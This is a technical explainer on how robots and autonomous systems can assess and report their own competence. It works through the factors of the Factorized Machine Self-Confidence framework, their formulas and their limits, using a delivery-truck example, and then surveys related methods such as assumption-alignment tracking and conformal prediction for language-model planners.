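| 75% chance of +1, 25% chance of −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The forecast with the rare disaster ranges from nearly perfect to very poor depending on α, a setting most operators would never see. Israelsen and colleagues prefer α = 1 because people can understand an average gain or shortfall, whereas squared shortfalls mean little to anyone without technical training.

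Another remedy is to calculate the score for several standards. If the operator lowers z* from 0 to −2, the robot that risks only small failures can no longer fall short, and its score rises to 1. The score of the robot that risks a disaster rises only to 0.81. A graph of the score against the standard would show this difference without any new mathematics. McGinley and Ahmed's *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* presents a similar prototype display for people who supervise a rover on the moon. It shows the forecast distribution of total reward, with several possible standards marked on it, next to a map of the rover's expected routes. The supervisor can see how the reported confidence changes with the standard before deciding whether to send the rover.

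### Ranking outcomes instead of adding up rewards

The display still requires the supervisor to think in units of reward, which can be unhelpful. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, the 2025 study of a small surveillance aircraft, the software earns 10 for each target it visits and loses 0.01 for each time step at ground level, which normally means a crash. These values produced sensible flights, but a supervisor who took them literally would conclude that a crash hardly matters.

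The study uses a version called generalized outcome assessment, in which a person ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. For the truck, the ranks might be 1 if the gang captures it, 2 if it arrives late and 3 if it arrives on time. The person then chooses the lowest acceptable rank, z*. If P(z) is the share of simulated runs that end with rank z, the two averages become

UPM = sum of (z − z* + 1) × P(z) over ranks at or above z*

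LPM = sum of (z* − z) × P(z) over ranks below z*

and the formula for the score stays the same. The extra 1 ensures that an outcome that only just meets the standard counts as a success. Without it, such an outcome would add nothing to either average.

Suppose the simulations give a 0.2 chance of capture, a 0.3 chance of arriving late and a 0.5 chance of arriving on time. If a late delivery is acceptable, as it might be when restocking a canteen, UPM is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.3 and LPM is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The score is 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73. If the delivery must arrive on time, as it might for a wedding, UPM is 0.5 and LPM is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7, so the score is about −0.17. Two dispatchers could therefore use the same forecast and reach opposite decisions.

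If there are only two ranks, success and failure, the score is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of success, so a score of 0.5 means a 75 percent chance. This conversion doesn't work with more ranks. The truck has a 50 percent chance of arriving on time, which would give a score of 0 with only two ranks. Its score is −0.17 because the scoring formula counts a capture as twice as far below the standard as a late arrival.

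That factor of two comes only from the order of the list. Most companies would consider losing a truck far more than twice as bad as a late delivery. The person who writes the list can also change the score by accident. If they split late arrivals into "slightly late" and "very late", with a 0.15 chance of each, the score for an arrival on time drops from −0.17 to −0.35, although the delivery hasn't changed. Ranks are easier to understand than rewards, but someone still has to decide how many there are, and an operator comparing two robots should check that both use the same list.

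The robot can also calculate a separate score for each thing the operator cares about, such as delivery time and damage to the cargo. Then nobody has to decide whether doughnuts that arrive late but intact are a better outcome than doughnuts that arrive on time but crushed.

### Forecasts from a learned model of the world

All of these calculations need a simulator. The truck's designers could write down the transition probabilities for a small road network, but that is hard to do for an aircraft in gusty wind or a robot arm that pushes a rolling ball. Engineers can instead use recordings of earlier runs to train a neural network, called a learned world model, that predicts the next state from the present state and action. In *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2022) used such a model to apply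 outcome assessment to a simulated surveillance drone. They calculated both the reward-based score and the ranked version, and considered the ranked version more intuitive. They tested only whether the drone could hold a given altitude and keep its sensor on a single target zone.

A learned model has to predict a whole task from one observation of the starting state. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so small errors can grow over a hundred steps. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, tested how accurate such forecasts were. They trained their model on runs in which the robot acted at random, so that the model could forecast the results of any policy, not only the one used in training.

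The researchers' design keeps a memory of earlier steps and draws random samples of what might happen next. They compared it with a network that has no memory and assumes bell-shaped uncertainty at each step, and with one that has a memory but makes a single prediction with no randomness. The tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart and pushing a ball to a target with a two-jointed arm. In some versions, the researchers added random noise to the robot's actions. In another, they varied the arm's strength between 50 and 100 percent without giving the model this information. Each network forecast the chance of success from about 1,000 starting points. The table gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast chance and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and always forecasting a 50 percent chance would score 0.25.

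| Task | Memory and random samples | No memory, bell-shaped uncertainty | Memory, single prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| Pole, with noise | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Ball, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Ball, with noise | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Ball, hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

On the pole task without noise, the three designs did about equally well. With noise, the single-prediction network did much worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent, because it could only forecast certain success or certain failure. A robot with that network would have given its operator confident reports that were often wrong. The network with memory and random samples did best on every task.

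Acharya and colleagues turned forecasts into plain statements such as "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds". Each statement came from 100 simulated runs from one starting position, and they could use the same runs to answer other questions, such as whether the ball would exceed a certain speed. The operator chooses the standard, as in outcome assessment, but gets a probability instead of a score from −1 to 1. A probability is easier to understand and to check against results, but it doesn't show how badly the other 17 percent of runs went.

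This model covered only randomness in the world, such as noise in the arm's movements. It left out uncertainty due to limited training data, which engineers can reduce by collecting more. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents* (2022), the same three researchers used groups of learned models to estimate both. The two are hard to separate, because a model trained on few examples can count its own errors as randomness in the world, which makes its forecasts too vague.

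Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, tried to prevent this by estimating uncertainty in two steps. They first trained several networks on the same data and used the disagreement between their forecasts to measure ignorance. They then trained another network to predict the remaining difference between those forecasts and what happened. They tested the method on 250 starting conditions for the ball-pushing arm and 250 for a simulated drone carrying a payload of unknown weight. Both tasks had a time limit.

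With plenty of training data, the new method had a Brier score of 0.072 for the arm and 0.190 for the drone, while the researchers' 2022 design scored 0.391 and 0.272. With much less data, the new method scored 0.061 and 0.245, against 0.439 and 0.327 for the older design. The new method was clearly better, but with little data its drone forecasts were hardly more useful than always answering 50 percent, which scores 0.25. The older design had scored 0.119 on the noisy ball task in 2022, when the arm had different noise and a different definition of success, so a design that forecasts well on one version of a task may not do so on a similar one.

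### An aircraft's forecasts in calm and windy weather

The 2025 aircraft study shows what a supervisor might see in practice. The researchers simulated a small fixed-wing aircraft, with a wingspan of 2.6 metres, on a 60-second mission to visit up to six targets by passing within 25 metres of each. The aircraft planned its route with a neural network trained on 40,000 one-minute flights with random controls. For the forecasts, the researchers ran 25 flights in calm air and 25 in a wind of about 7 metres per second in Gazebo, a detailed flight simulator. The study involved no real flights and no human supervisors.

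The aircraft finished with an average of 52 percent of its battery left in calm air and 27 percent in the wind, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points in both cases. It reached its first target after an average of 17 seconds in calm air and 16 seconds in the wind, but the times varied twice as much in the wind. It almost always visited three targets in calm air, while in the wind it visited anywhere from none to four, with an average of 2.5.

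*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* converts the scores into words. A score above 0.5 is "very good" and one below −0.5 is "very bad", with "good", "fair" and "bad" in between. A supervisor could then ask questions and get these answers:

| Question | Calm air | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Will it finish with at least 40% of its battery? | Very good | Very bad |
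| Will it reach a target within 20 seconds? | Very good | Very good |
| Will it visit at least three targets? | Very good | Fair |
| Will it visit at least four targets? | Very bad | Very bad |

These answers would help a supervisor who needs a battery reserve decide to keep the aircraft on the ground in windy weather. The standard matters because a supervisor who asked only about the first target would see no difference between the two conditions. The answer for that target was "very good" even in the wind, although some of those flights didn't reach one until the last few seconds of the mission.

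The words can also suggest more certainty than the forecast supports. The study describes "very good" as a high certainty of success, yet if the battery levels in calm air followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, the aircraft would finish with at least 40 percent charge on only about 70 percent of flights. The score is above 0.5 because the successful flights tend to beat the standard by more than the others miss it. On the same assumption, "very bad" in the wind would mean about a 29 percent chance of success. A supervisor who took "very good" to mean nearly certain would be surprised on about three calm flights in ten. Showing the probability next to the word would prevent this with very little effort.

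Twenty-five simulated flights are also too few to reveal rare failures. If all 25 succeed, the score is 1, but the simulator's true failure rate could still be as high as 11 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The robot with a 1 percent chance of disaster would get through 25 runs without one about 78 percent of the time, and would then score 1 instead of 0.5. A thousand runs would almost always include several disasters.

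Simulating the 25 flights took about 47 seconds on a laptop, and calculating the scores took less than a thousandth of a second. At the same speed, 1,000 flights would take about half an hour, which a supervisor could allow before a planned mission but not in an emergency. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes software that repeats the forecast during a task when something unexpected happens. On the simulated aircraft's 60-second mission, a new forecast from 25 simulated flights would arrive when the mission was nearly over, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air to wait for it.

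## What could make the robot's forecast wrong, and can it tell?

Outcome assessment treats the truck's plan, map and goals as correct, and the other four self-confidence factors are supposed to check them. All five belong to a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, which Israelsen and colleagues describe most fully in a paper released in 2024 and published in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* in December 2025.

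Each factor concerns a different part of the robot's decision-making. The table adapts Israelsen and colleagues' examples of how changes to the doughnut delivery should affect the scores.

| Factor | Question | What should lower the score | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Are the likely results good enough? | An extra stop far from the destination | Formula, tried in simulation |
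| Solver quality | Is the plan good enough, given the model? | Less computation for planning | Formula, tried in simulation |
| Model validity | Does the model match the world closely enough? | A coarser map or longer time steps | Candidate statistical tests |
| Intent alignment | Do the model and rewards reflect what the user wants? | Unclear instructions | Candidate methods for part of it |
| Past experience | What do earlier runs suggest? | Earlier failures on the same roads | Ideas only |

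In 2022, Israelsen and Ahmed wrote that researchers had studied only the first two factors and had assumed the other three were ideal. The later paper still gives formulas only for the first two. It doesn't present the list as complete, and some tasks need fewer factors. For example, solver quality doesn't matter if the truck can solve a small network exactly.

### When an unfinished plan looks like a hard task

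On the easiest of the three road networks in the outcome experiments, the truck scored well when the solver had time to finish its plan. Israelsen and colleagues also simulated deliveries on that network with an unfinished plan. Every simulated result fell below zero, so the outcome score was −1, the same as on the hardest network, where no plan could get the truck through.

Both scores correctly forecast what will happen if the truck leaves with the policy it has. But the dispatcher should cancel on the hardest network and let the solver run longer on the easiest. A dispatcher who sees only the outcome score will probably cancel in both cases, and cancelling on the easiest network is disuse caused by an accurate report.

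A solver quality score would separate the two cases, because it would be low only for the unfinished plan. In their 2018 paper, Israelsen and colleagues compare solver quality to an athlete's ability and outcome assessment to the athlete's view of how the game will end. A very able athlete may be too far behind to win, while a poor and naive one may misjudge the game, so others shouldn't rely on that athlete's view.

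An outcome score fairly measures how hard the task is only if the plan is good, but a solver quality score is no less trustworthy when the task is hard. Both scores depend on the model, which the software uses to simulate the results. The model is useful only if it describes the task the user had in mind, so a problem with the instructions can spoil every later score, even if the model, the solver and the simulations all work as designed.

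Improving one factor can also lower another. If the designers divide the truck's map into shorter stretches of road, the model becomes more realistic, but the solver has more states to search. Unless it gets more computing time, it will find a worse plan, and solver quality will fall.

### Rating a plan without knowing the best one

Israelsen and colleagues rate the truck's planner by comparing it with a trusted planner, a program that may use far more time, memory and processing power than the truck has. The best possible plan would be a more obvious standard, but if the truck had that plan, it would simply use it. The trusted planner doesn't need to find perfect plans, but the closer it comes, the stricter the comparison.

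Planners can work so differently that their plans can't be compared directly. One planner may choose an action for every possible state, while another considers only the states that the truck could soon reach. A plan that covers more states isn't necessarily better, because its choices could all be poor. Israelsen and colleagues therefore simulate the task many times with each plan and compare the distributions of total reward, which works for any kind of planner.

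This leaves the problem that the trusted planner is too slow to run before every delivery. Israelsen and colleagues borrow a solution from research on predicting how long an algorithm will take on a particular problem. The steps are as follows:

1. Engineers run the trusted planner in advance on many training tasks and simulate the results.
2. They train a model to predict the average and spread of the trusted planner's rewards from features of the task, such as the number of intersections. They call this a surrogate model, because it stands in for the trusted planner.
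3. Before a new delivery, the truck's own planner makes a plan, and the software simulates it.
4. The software compares the simulated rewards with the surrogate's prediction.

Assessing solver quality adds little to the wait before the truck leaves, because most of the extra work happens in advance and the truck already has to simulate its own plan for outcome assessment.

### The formula

Let μ and σ be the average and standard deviation of the total reward, with the subscript c for the truck's own planner (the "candidate") and t for the trusted one. The calculation begins with the Hellinger distance, H, which measures how little two probability distributions overlap. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For two bell-shaped distributions,

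H² = 1 − √(2σ_cσ_t / (σ_c² + σ_t²)) × exp(−(μ_c − μ_t)² / (4(σ_c² + σ_t²)))

The distance doesn't show which planner did better, or whether the difference is large enough to matter. Israelsen and colleagues give an example in which the averages are 1 and 2 and both spreads are tiny. The distributions hardly overlap, so H is almost 1. But if rewards on the training tasks range from −1,000 to 1,000, a difference of 1 is trivial. The next step therefore compares the difference in averages with the range of rewards in the training data, from r_L to r_H:

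f = |μ_c − μ_t| / (r_H − r_L)

M = √f × H if the truck's planner has the higher average, and −√f × H if it has the lower one

Solver quality = 2 / (1 + e^(−5M))

A score of 1 means the truck's planner is about as good as the trusted one. Scores near 0 mean it is much worse, and scores near 2 mean it is much better. In the example, the planner that averages 2 gets a score of only 1.06 against the one that averages 1.

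Suppose the trusted planner would average a reward of 400 on tonight's delivery and the truck's planner would average 100, both with a standard deviation of 300. If rewards in training spanned 4,000 points, H is 0.34, f is 0.075 and M is −0.09, which gives a score of 0.77. If they spanned only 400 points, the same shortfall gives a score of 0.37.

The 2024 paper prints two of these steps differently, apparently by mistake. It subtracts the truck's average from the trusted planner's, which would give the worse planner the higher score. The 2018 version subtracts in the right order. Both papers also divide M by 5 instead of multiplying it by 5, yet both say the score levels off when M is near 1 or −1. At M = 1, multiplying gives 1.99, close to the maximum, while dividing gives only 1.10. Multiplying also fits the papers' table of examples better. Dividing would raise the truck's score from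 0.77 to 0.99 and hide the problem.

Even in its corrected form, the formula doesn't always give a lower score to a more erratic planner. If both planners have the same average, f is zero and the score is exactly 1, however much more erratic the truck's planner is. If the truck's planner has the higher average, extra spread can raise its score. With an average 300 points above the trusted planner's and the other figures as before, it would score 1.23. Doubling its standard deviation to 600 would raise that to 1.26. A dispatcher who needs to avoid losing a truck would want extra spread to lower the score.

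The formula also summarises each planner's rewards by an average and a spread, as if they followed a bell curve. The truck's two clusters of rewards don't fit that shape. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation sometimes fits poorly, and give another version of the distance that compares histograms, but they found that the simpler version often captures enough to be useful.

### How far ahead the truck has to look

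Israelsen and colleagues tested the score on Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible sequences of actions from the truck's current position and gradually concentrates on those that seem to earn the most. The search depth is how many actions ahead it looks. A shallow search is quick but can miss a trap a few streets away.

The first test used a small network with 13 intersections. The truck reached the neighbouring intersection it was aiming for 70 percent of the time and otherwise ended up at a different one. The researchers tried every depth from 1 to 10, with depth 9 as the trusted planner. Depths 6 to 10 performed about equally well, while depths 1 to 3 were much worse. A company that used only this network might reasonably set the depth to 6 to save computation.

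On a larger network with 45 intersections, the researchers tried depths from 1 to 28 in steps of three, with depth 25 as the trusted planner. Only depths 22 and 28 came close to it. Depths 7 and 10 performed very badly, even though the planner ran 1,000 simulations to choose its actions, up from 100 on the small network. A search deep enough for one delivery was therefore far too shallow for another of the same kind. This is a good reason to have a solver quality score, because a dispatcher who had seen the truck do well on small networks would have no reason to expect it to do worse on a larger one.

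Searching further ahead didn't always help. On the larger network, a search depth of 1 scored 0.83, better than any depth from 4 to 19. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the moderately deep searches detected enough danger to make the truck hesitate, and it lost 200 points for every step on the road. A company that raised its planner's depth from 4 to 8 would probably see no benefit on this network, and might wrongly conclude that planning wasn't the problem.

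The scores also depend on which trusted planner serves as the reference. If the company had used depth 10 as its reference on the larger network, a truck with the same depth would have scored 1 despite its very poor plans. Israelsen and colleagues noted in 2018 that a reference planner may be anything from optimal to "abysmal", and will probably do very badly on some tasks. A display of solver quality should therefore name the reference planner, just as a display of the outcome score should name the competency standard.

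### Predicting what the trusted planner would do

In both of those tests, the researchers ran the trusted planner on the same road network, so they didn't need a surrogate. To build a surrogate, they generated 500 random delivery problems with 8 to 35 intersections. They left out 159 in which the roads were too dense for people to read easily, or the truck started too close to its destination or the gang. They then trained small neural networks on the remaining 341 to predict the average reward and its uncertainty.

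The researchers returned to the 13-intersection network with the surrogate and varied how reliably the truck reached the intersection its planner chose. When it did so 25 percent of the time, a planner with a depth of 3 did slightly better than the surrogate's prediction for the trusted planner, and at 75 percent it did slightly worse. A planner with a depth of 1 did moderately worse than the prediction at 25 percent and much worse at 75 percent. This makes sense, because planning far ahead helps little when the truck usually ends up somewhere else.

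These results are hard to interpret because the paper gives the trusted planner's depth as 8 in the main text but as 3 in the appendix on training the surrogate. If the appendix is right, the depth-3 planner was compared with a prediction of its own performance, so a score close to 1 would be unsurprising.

A larger problem is that this surrogate uses only two features, the number of intersections and the chance that the truck moves as intended. Two networks with 20 intersections each can match on both features, even if the gang starts on the far side of the map in one and between the truck and its destination in the other. The surrogate predicts the same rewards for both networks. On the second, even an excellent plan will earn less than predicted, which will lower the solver quality score. The score would then fail at its purpose of distinguishing a bad plan from a hard task.

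The appendix contains some sign of this. Israelsen and colleagues rated the trusted planner itself on the 341 networks. With a perfect surrogate, it would have scored about 1 every time, but the scores varied, and some networks had low scores for both solver quality and outcome. Simulated deliveries succeeded more often when both scores were high. This is some evidence that the two scores can forecast success, but it doesn't show that solver quality measured the planner.

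Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that other features probably matter, such as the gang's distance from the destination. They kept the surrogate simple to show that the method works without a specially designed model. They also argue that the surrogate's errors matter less when the truck's planner is far better or worse than the trusted one. When the planners are close, though, an error could easily change which one looks better.

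A surrogate may also fail without warning on unfamiliar tasks. The 45-intersection network lies outside the range of the training problems, but an ordinary neural network would still give a prediction for it, with no sign that the prediction was a guess. A surrogate meant to catch an overconfident planner could therefore be overconfident itself. The 2018 paper recommends that a surrogate also estimate its own uncertainty, so that people know where to trust it.

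### Does the world behave as the model predicts?

A good score for the solver shows only that the plan suits the model. To check the model, the truck can log every state, action and reward during its deliveries. Its software can then run a goodness-of-fit test, which measures how plausible it is that the model would have produced those records.

Suppose the model assumes the truck reaches its chosen intersection 70 percent of the time, but the log shows it did so on only 50 of the last 100 attempts. If the model were right, a result that low would occur less than once in 10,000 sets of 100 attempts. The engineers should look for a cause, such as worn steering, and the dispatcher should be suspicious of any forecast from that model.

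A model can fail a test and still be accurate enough to use. With 100,000 attempts in the log, a test would almost certainly detect the difference between a true rate of 69 percent and the model's 70, though that difference would hardly affect most deliveries. Someone therefore has to set a competency standard for the model, which is the amount of error acceptable for the task. This is harder than setting a delivery deadline, because most dispatchers don't know how an error in a transition probability would affect their deliveries.

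Another possible measure is the surprise index, which Zagorecki and colleagues had earlier applied to models called Bayesian networks. It is roughly the probability the model gave to the event that happened, plus the probabilities of all other events that were no more likely, so a low value means a surprising event. Suppose the model gives the gang a 60 percent chance of riding straight on at a junction, a 30 percent chance of turning left and a 10 percent chance of turning back. The index is 0.1 if the gang turns back, 0.4 if it turns left and 1 if it rides straight on.

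A single low value means little, since a correct model would produce a value of 0.1 at about one such junction in ten. If the gang turns back at most junctions, the model is probably wrong. Conlon and colleagues combined a surprise index with outcome assessment, so that a robot makes a new forecast when events no longer fit its model.

These tests need data from real runs, and the truck has none from a new road network before its first delivery there. That is when a dispatcher would most like to know whether the model is right. Israelsen and colleagues suggest checking other properties of the model in advance. For example, a formal analysis might show that the truck has at least a certain chance of escaping from any given junction. But this would only confirm that the model allows safe plans, and the real roads might not allow them.

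The tests are also easiest when designers have written down the transition probabilities. Many robots instead use a simulator or neural network that produces possible next states without listing their probabilities. Israelsen and colleagues describe goodness-of-fit tests for such models as an open challenge.

### Does the robot have the right task?

Correctness, one of the two parts of intent alignment, is whether the rewards match the user's preferences. A very late delivery scores worse than an early robbery under the truck's rewards, and a dispatcher could reveal the mismatch by ranking a few sample journeys. Researchers have methods for working out a person's preferences from their choices, such as inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for rewards that would explain the person's behaviour. Israelsen and colleagues think engineers could adapt these methods to score correctness.

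This kind of mismatch may not show up in the outcome score. If the software measures outcomes by total reward, it evaluates the truck with the same mistaken numbers it used to choose the plan. The truck can then report high self-confidence while doing something the dispatcher would hate. The mismatch is more likely to show up if the software measures outcomes by delivery time instead.

Coverage is whether the model includes everything relevant to the task. If it has no information about the condition of the doughnuts, it can't distinguish a smooth journey from one that crushes half the cargo, and no choice of rewards for its existing states will fix that. The dispatcher may have left out the cargo's condition because it seemed too obvious to mention.

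No one has a satisfactory way to measure coverage. Israelsen and colleagues say a measure should rise when designers add relevant information and fall when they remove it. It should also give the same score to the infinitely many models that describe the task equally well in different ways. The researchers know of no technique for checking whether a model can represent all of a user's goals, or whether it does. They suggest that language models might help by asking users about their goals and checking the answers. That could uncover the dispatcher's concern about crushed doughnuts, but only if the subject came up.

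### What earlier runs can add

The tests for the model and the solver examine each separately, whereas past experience would use the results of real tasks, where the two work together. In the 2018 paper, Israelsen and colleagues use the example of an unmanned ground vehicle that must escape a pursuer on a road network. On its first mission, the vehicle should score 0 for this factor, on a scale from −1 to 1, because there is no evidence either way. If it has done badly on the same roads before, it should score below 0.

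This factor could also draw on other tasks and other robots. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices lead the gang to give up chases after a fixed number of steps, or to wait in ambush where trucks can't easily escape. The truck's model includes neither strategy. But another company's trucks may have met the gang, or the same truck may have seen the ambushes during another delivery. The truck's software could use this experience to adjust its self-confidence even before anyone rewrote the model.

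Deciding which experiences count is difficult. Ten ambushes of bread vans on the same roads are clearly relevant to a doughnut truck, but ten in another city, with a different gang and faster vans, may not be. If the software uses only nearly identical tasks, it will have very little data, and if it uses loosely similar ones, it may lower the truck's self-confidence for no good reason. Israelsen and colleagues propose thresholds for how much different kinds of experience should influence the score, but no way to set them. They also suggest that past experience could override the model and solver scores in some cases, but don't specify which.

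### Five scores or one?

A dispatcher with only a minute to decide may not want five numbers. Israelsen and colleagues consider two simple ways to report them, showing either every relevant score or only the worst. Showing every relevant score helps people find the cause of a problem, and it would let the dispatcher tell the truck with an unfinished plan from the one with an impossible delivery. The worst score alone is quicker to read, and it reflects how one serious weakness can ruin a delivery even if everything else is fine.

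The lowest number isn't always the worst score, because the scales differ. Outcome assessment runs from −1 to 1 and solver quality from 0 to 2. If the truck has an outcome score of 0.2 and a solver quality of 0.3, the outcome score is lower, but it means the expected result is above the standard, while the solver quality means the plan is much worse than the trusted planner's. Subtracting 1 from solver quality gives −0.7, which correctly makes it the lower score. Even then, a difference of 0.1 may be more serious on one scale than on the other.

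Leaving out factors can make a summary that reports only the lowest score look better than it should. The lowest of two scores can never be lower than the lowest of all five, so omitting model validity, intent alignment and past experience can only raise the reported score or leave it unchanged. A display that shows only the lowest score should therefore also list the factors the software didn't check.

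## What other methods let a robot judge its competence, including robots run by large learned models?

Outcome assessment and solver quality both need a model of the task that software can simulate, and some designers don't have one or don't trust the one they have. *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024), by Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, covers a wider range of methods and sorts them into three families. Roughly, test-based methods check whether the robot and its surroundings meet certain conditions. Learning-based methods use earlier runs to predict how the next one will go. Knowledge-based methods reason from a description of the task, as outcome assessment does with the truck's map. Some methods belong to more than one family.

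### Checking what the designers assumed

All planning software relies on assumptions, such as a clear camera image or wheels that turn at the expected speed. Gautam and colleagues proposed in 2022 that robots should track whether these assumptions hold, and Cao and colleagues developed the idea into a method called assumption-alignment tracking. Designers list the assumptions and write a small program for each, called an alignment checker, that tests whether the assumption holds before and during the task. Because designers can overlook an assumption, they also write progress checkers, which measure things like average speed or the share of the distance covered.

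The robot's planner estimates how much longer the task will take if every assumption holds. The method multiplies this estimate, C, by a correction, η:

forecast of total time = t + C × η

where t is the time already spent. To find η, the software searches its records for moments in earlier runs when the checkers gave similar readings, and looks up how much longer than planned the robot took from there. Each match produces its own forecast, and closer matches get more weight.

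Suppose the doughnut truck has driven for 10 minutes and its planner expects another 20. The three closest matches have corrections of 1, 1.5 and 2.5, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying the remaining 20 minutes by each correction gives total trip times of 30, 40 and 60 minutes. If the deadline is 45 minutes, the truck's chance of success is 0.5 + 0.3, or 80 percent.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots navigating mazes and on a real robot arm that had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks on a table. The arm did 30 training runs and 30 test runs, and the researchers altered the camera's settings in 20 of each. For all three robots, the forecasts were clearly higher in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed. Alignment checkers usually distinguished successful runs from failed ones earlier than progress checkers did, because a blurred camera image is visible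 before the robot falls behind.

The researchers also changed conditions during some runs. When they added noise to a simulated robot's camera after 60 seconds, the forecast based on alignment checkers dropped at once, but the forecast based on progress stayed high for a long time because the robot had done well until then. In another run, they damaged a wheel so badly that the robot drove in circles. The checkers detected the fault, but the alignment forecast still took a long time to fall because the records contained no damage that severe.

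In the test with the robot arm, a person moved each block just as the gripper reached for it. The checker that should have detected objects moving by themselves didn't work properly, and the alignment forecast wrongly favoured success. The progress checkers revealed the problem within about 40 seconds, so designers have good reason to use both kinds of checker.

The main drawback is the labour. For one of the simulated robots, the researchers wrote about 1,100 lines of code to run it and more than 2,700 to let it assess itself. Checking only the sensors gave nearly as good forecasts with much less effort, at least on that robot. A company that buys its planning software from a supplier may not know what the software assumes, and would have trouble writing the checkers.

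Of the five factors, the alignment checkers test model validity and the records supply past experience. Israelsen and colleagues had no formula for either. The method also lets an operator see which assumption failed, which a single score would not show.

### Searching for ways to break a plan

Kuter and Miller's 2015 knowledge-based measure doesn't need earlier runs. Their software searches a plan for events that could make it fail, then tries to change the plan to avoid them. The better the plan holds up after these changes, the more confident the system should be.

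Suppose the truck plans to cross a bridge and then follow the main road. The search might find that the plan fails if the bridge is closed, if the gang is waiting on the main road, or if a certain sensor stops working. If there is another bridge and a side street, the software can prepare for the first two events but not for the sensor failure. Knowing what could go wrong may be more useful to the dispatcher than a probability.

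Simply counting the surviving weaknesses would weight rare and common events equally, so the software still needs a rough estimate of how likely each event is. It also needs a description of what can go wrong, and if that description is incomplete, a plan will look more robust than it is.

### Learning when to act alone

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that uses its self-assessment to decide how much to do without human help. It can leave an action to a person, ask permission first, act while a person watches and can step in, or act alone. The robot learns from each approval, refusal and intervention how likely the person is to accept a given action in a given situation. Its planner then chooses an action and a level of autonomy together, taking into account how much of the person's time each choice would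 use.

Suppose a delivery robot must decide whether to ask permission before opening a door. Asking takes one minute of someone's time, and opening a door wrongly wastes 20 minutes. If the person always answers correctly, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5 percent. The robot might soon learn to open light doors by itself and keep asking about heavy ones. But it would need about 59 approvals in a row to be 95 percent confident that its error rate for a kind of door is below 5 percent, so a cautious robot will ask many questions at first.

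The robot also has to recognise which details matter. If it can't detect whether a door is locked, the person's answers will seem inconsistent, and it will keep asking about doors it could open.

A more basic problem is that the robot learns how competent it is from the person's reactions. If an operator distrusts it and refuses everything, it will learn not to act on its own and the disuse will become permanent, while an operator who approves everything without looking will teach it to act alone when it shouldn't. The method works best with people who already trust the robot appropriately, but helping people reach that point is one of the main reasons for having robots assess themselves.

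### Asking for help with unclear instructions

Large language models let people give robots instructions in ordinary language, but they also introduced a new way for robots to fail. *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), by Ren, Dixit and colleagues, gives the example of a robot asked to put a bowl in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. A language model plans the robot's actions by writing several possible next steps and scoring each one. The scores aren't dependable probabilities, and the model can strongly favour the wrong bowl.

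Ren and colleagues used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns undependable scores into a set of options that contains the right one as often as the user requires. It works as follows:

1. People collect example situations and mark the correct next step in each.
2. The software calculates how badly the model scored each correct step, as 1 minus its score.
3. It sorts these values and chooses a cutoff, q, that most of them don't exceed. With 99 examples and a target of 90 percent, q is the 90th smallest value.
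4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose q is 0.7, so the robot keeps options that score at least 0.3. If the plastic bowl scores 0.45 and the metal one 0.40, the robot keeps both and asks which to use. If there is only one bowl and it scores 0.85, the robot goes ahead without asking.

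If the new situation comes from the same mixture as the 99 examples, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it falls within the cutoff and the correct step is in the set. This holds even if the model's scores are poor, but the sets are then larger and the robot asks more often.

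The guarantee holds on average across situations, so the robot may still do poorly in some of them, such as cluttered kitchens. If the robot moves to a hospital, the guarantee no longer holds because the old examples don't represent its new work. The method also covers only the choice of the next step, so a robot that chooses the right bowl can still drop it.

This is one of the few methods that deal with intent alignment, though it only addresses ambiguous instructions. It wouldn't reveal a preference the user forgot to mention if none of the options reflected it.

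### From a range of results to a chance of success

Guyer and Dietterich applied conformal prediction to a robot's total reward in *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (2022). Conformal methods usually start from a probability, such as 90 percent, and produce a range that the truck's total reward will fall within with that probability, such as −200 to 600. An operator more often has the range and wants the probability, for example the chance that the total will be at least zero. Guyer and Dietterich adapted the method to compute this probability, which the robot can update at every step, raising an alarm if it falls too low.

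The software first learns to predict the distribution of the final reward from the robot's current state. It then corrects the predictions using complete runs that it didn't learn from. If only 80 percent of these runs end within ranges that should contain 90 percent, the ranges are too narrow, so the software widens them. In experiments on two problems, the corrected probabilities matched the outcomes well.

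This method serves much the same purpose as outcome assessment, and the user still supplies the standard. Its advantage is that it corrects the forecast using real or simulated runs, but it needs many complete runs with the same policy under similar conditions.

### Does a sure movement mean a likely success?

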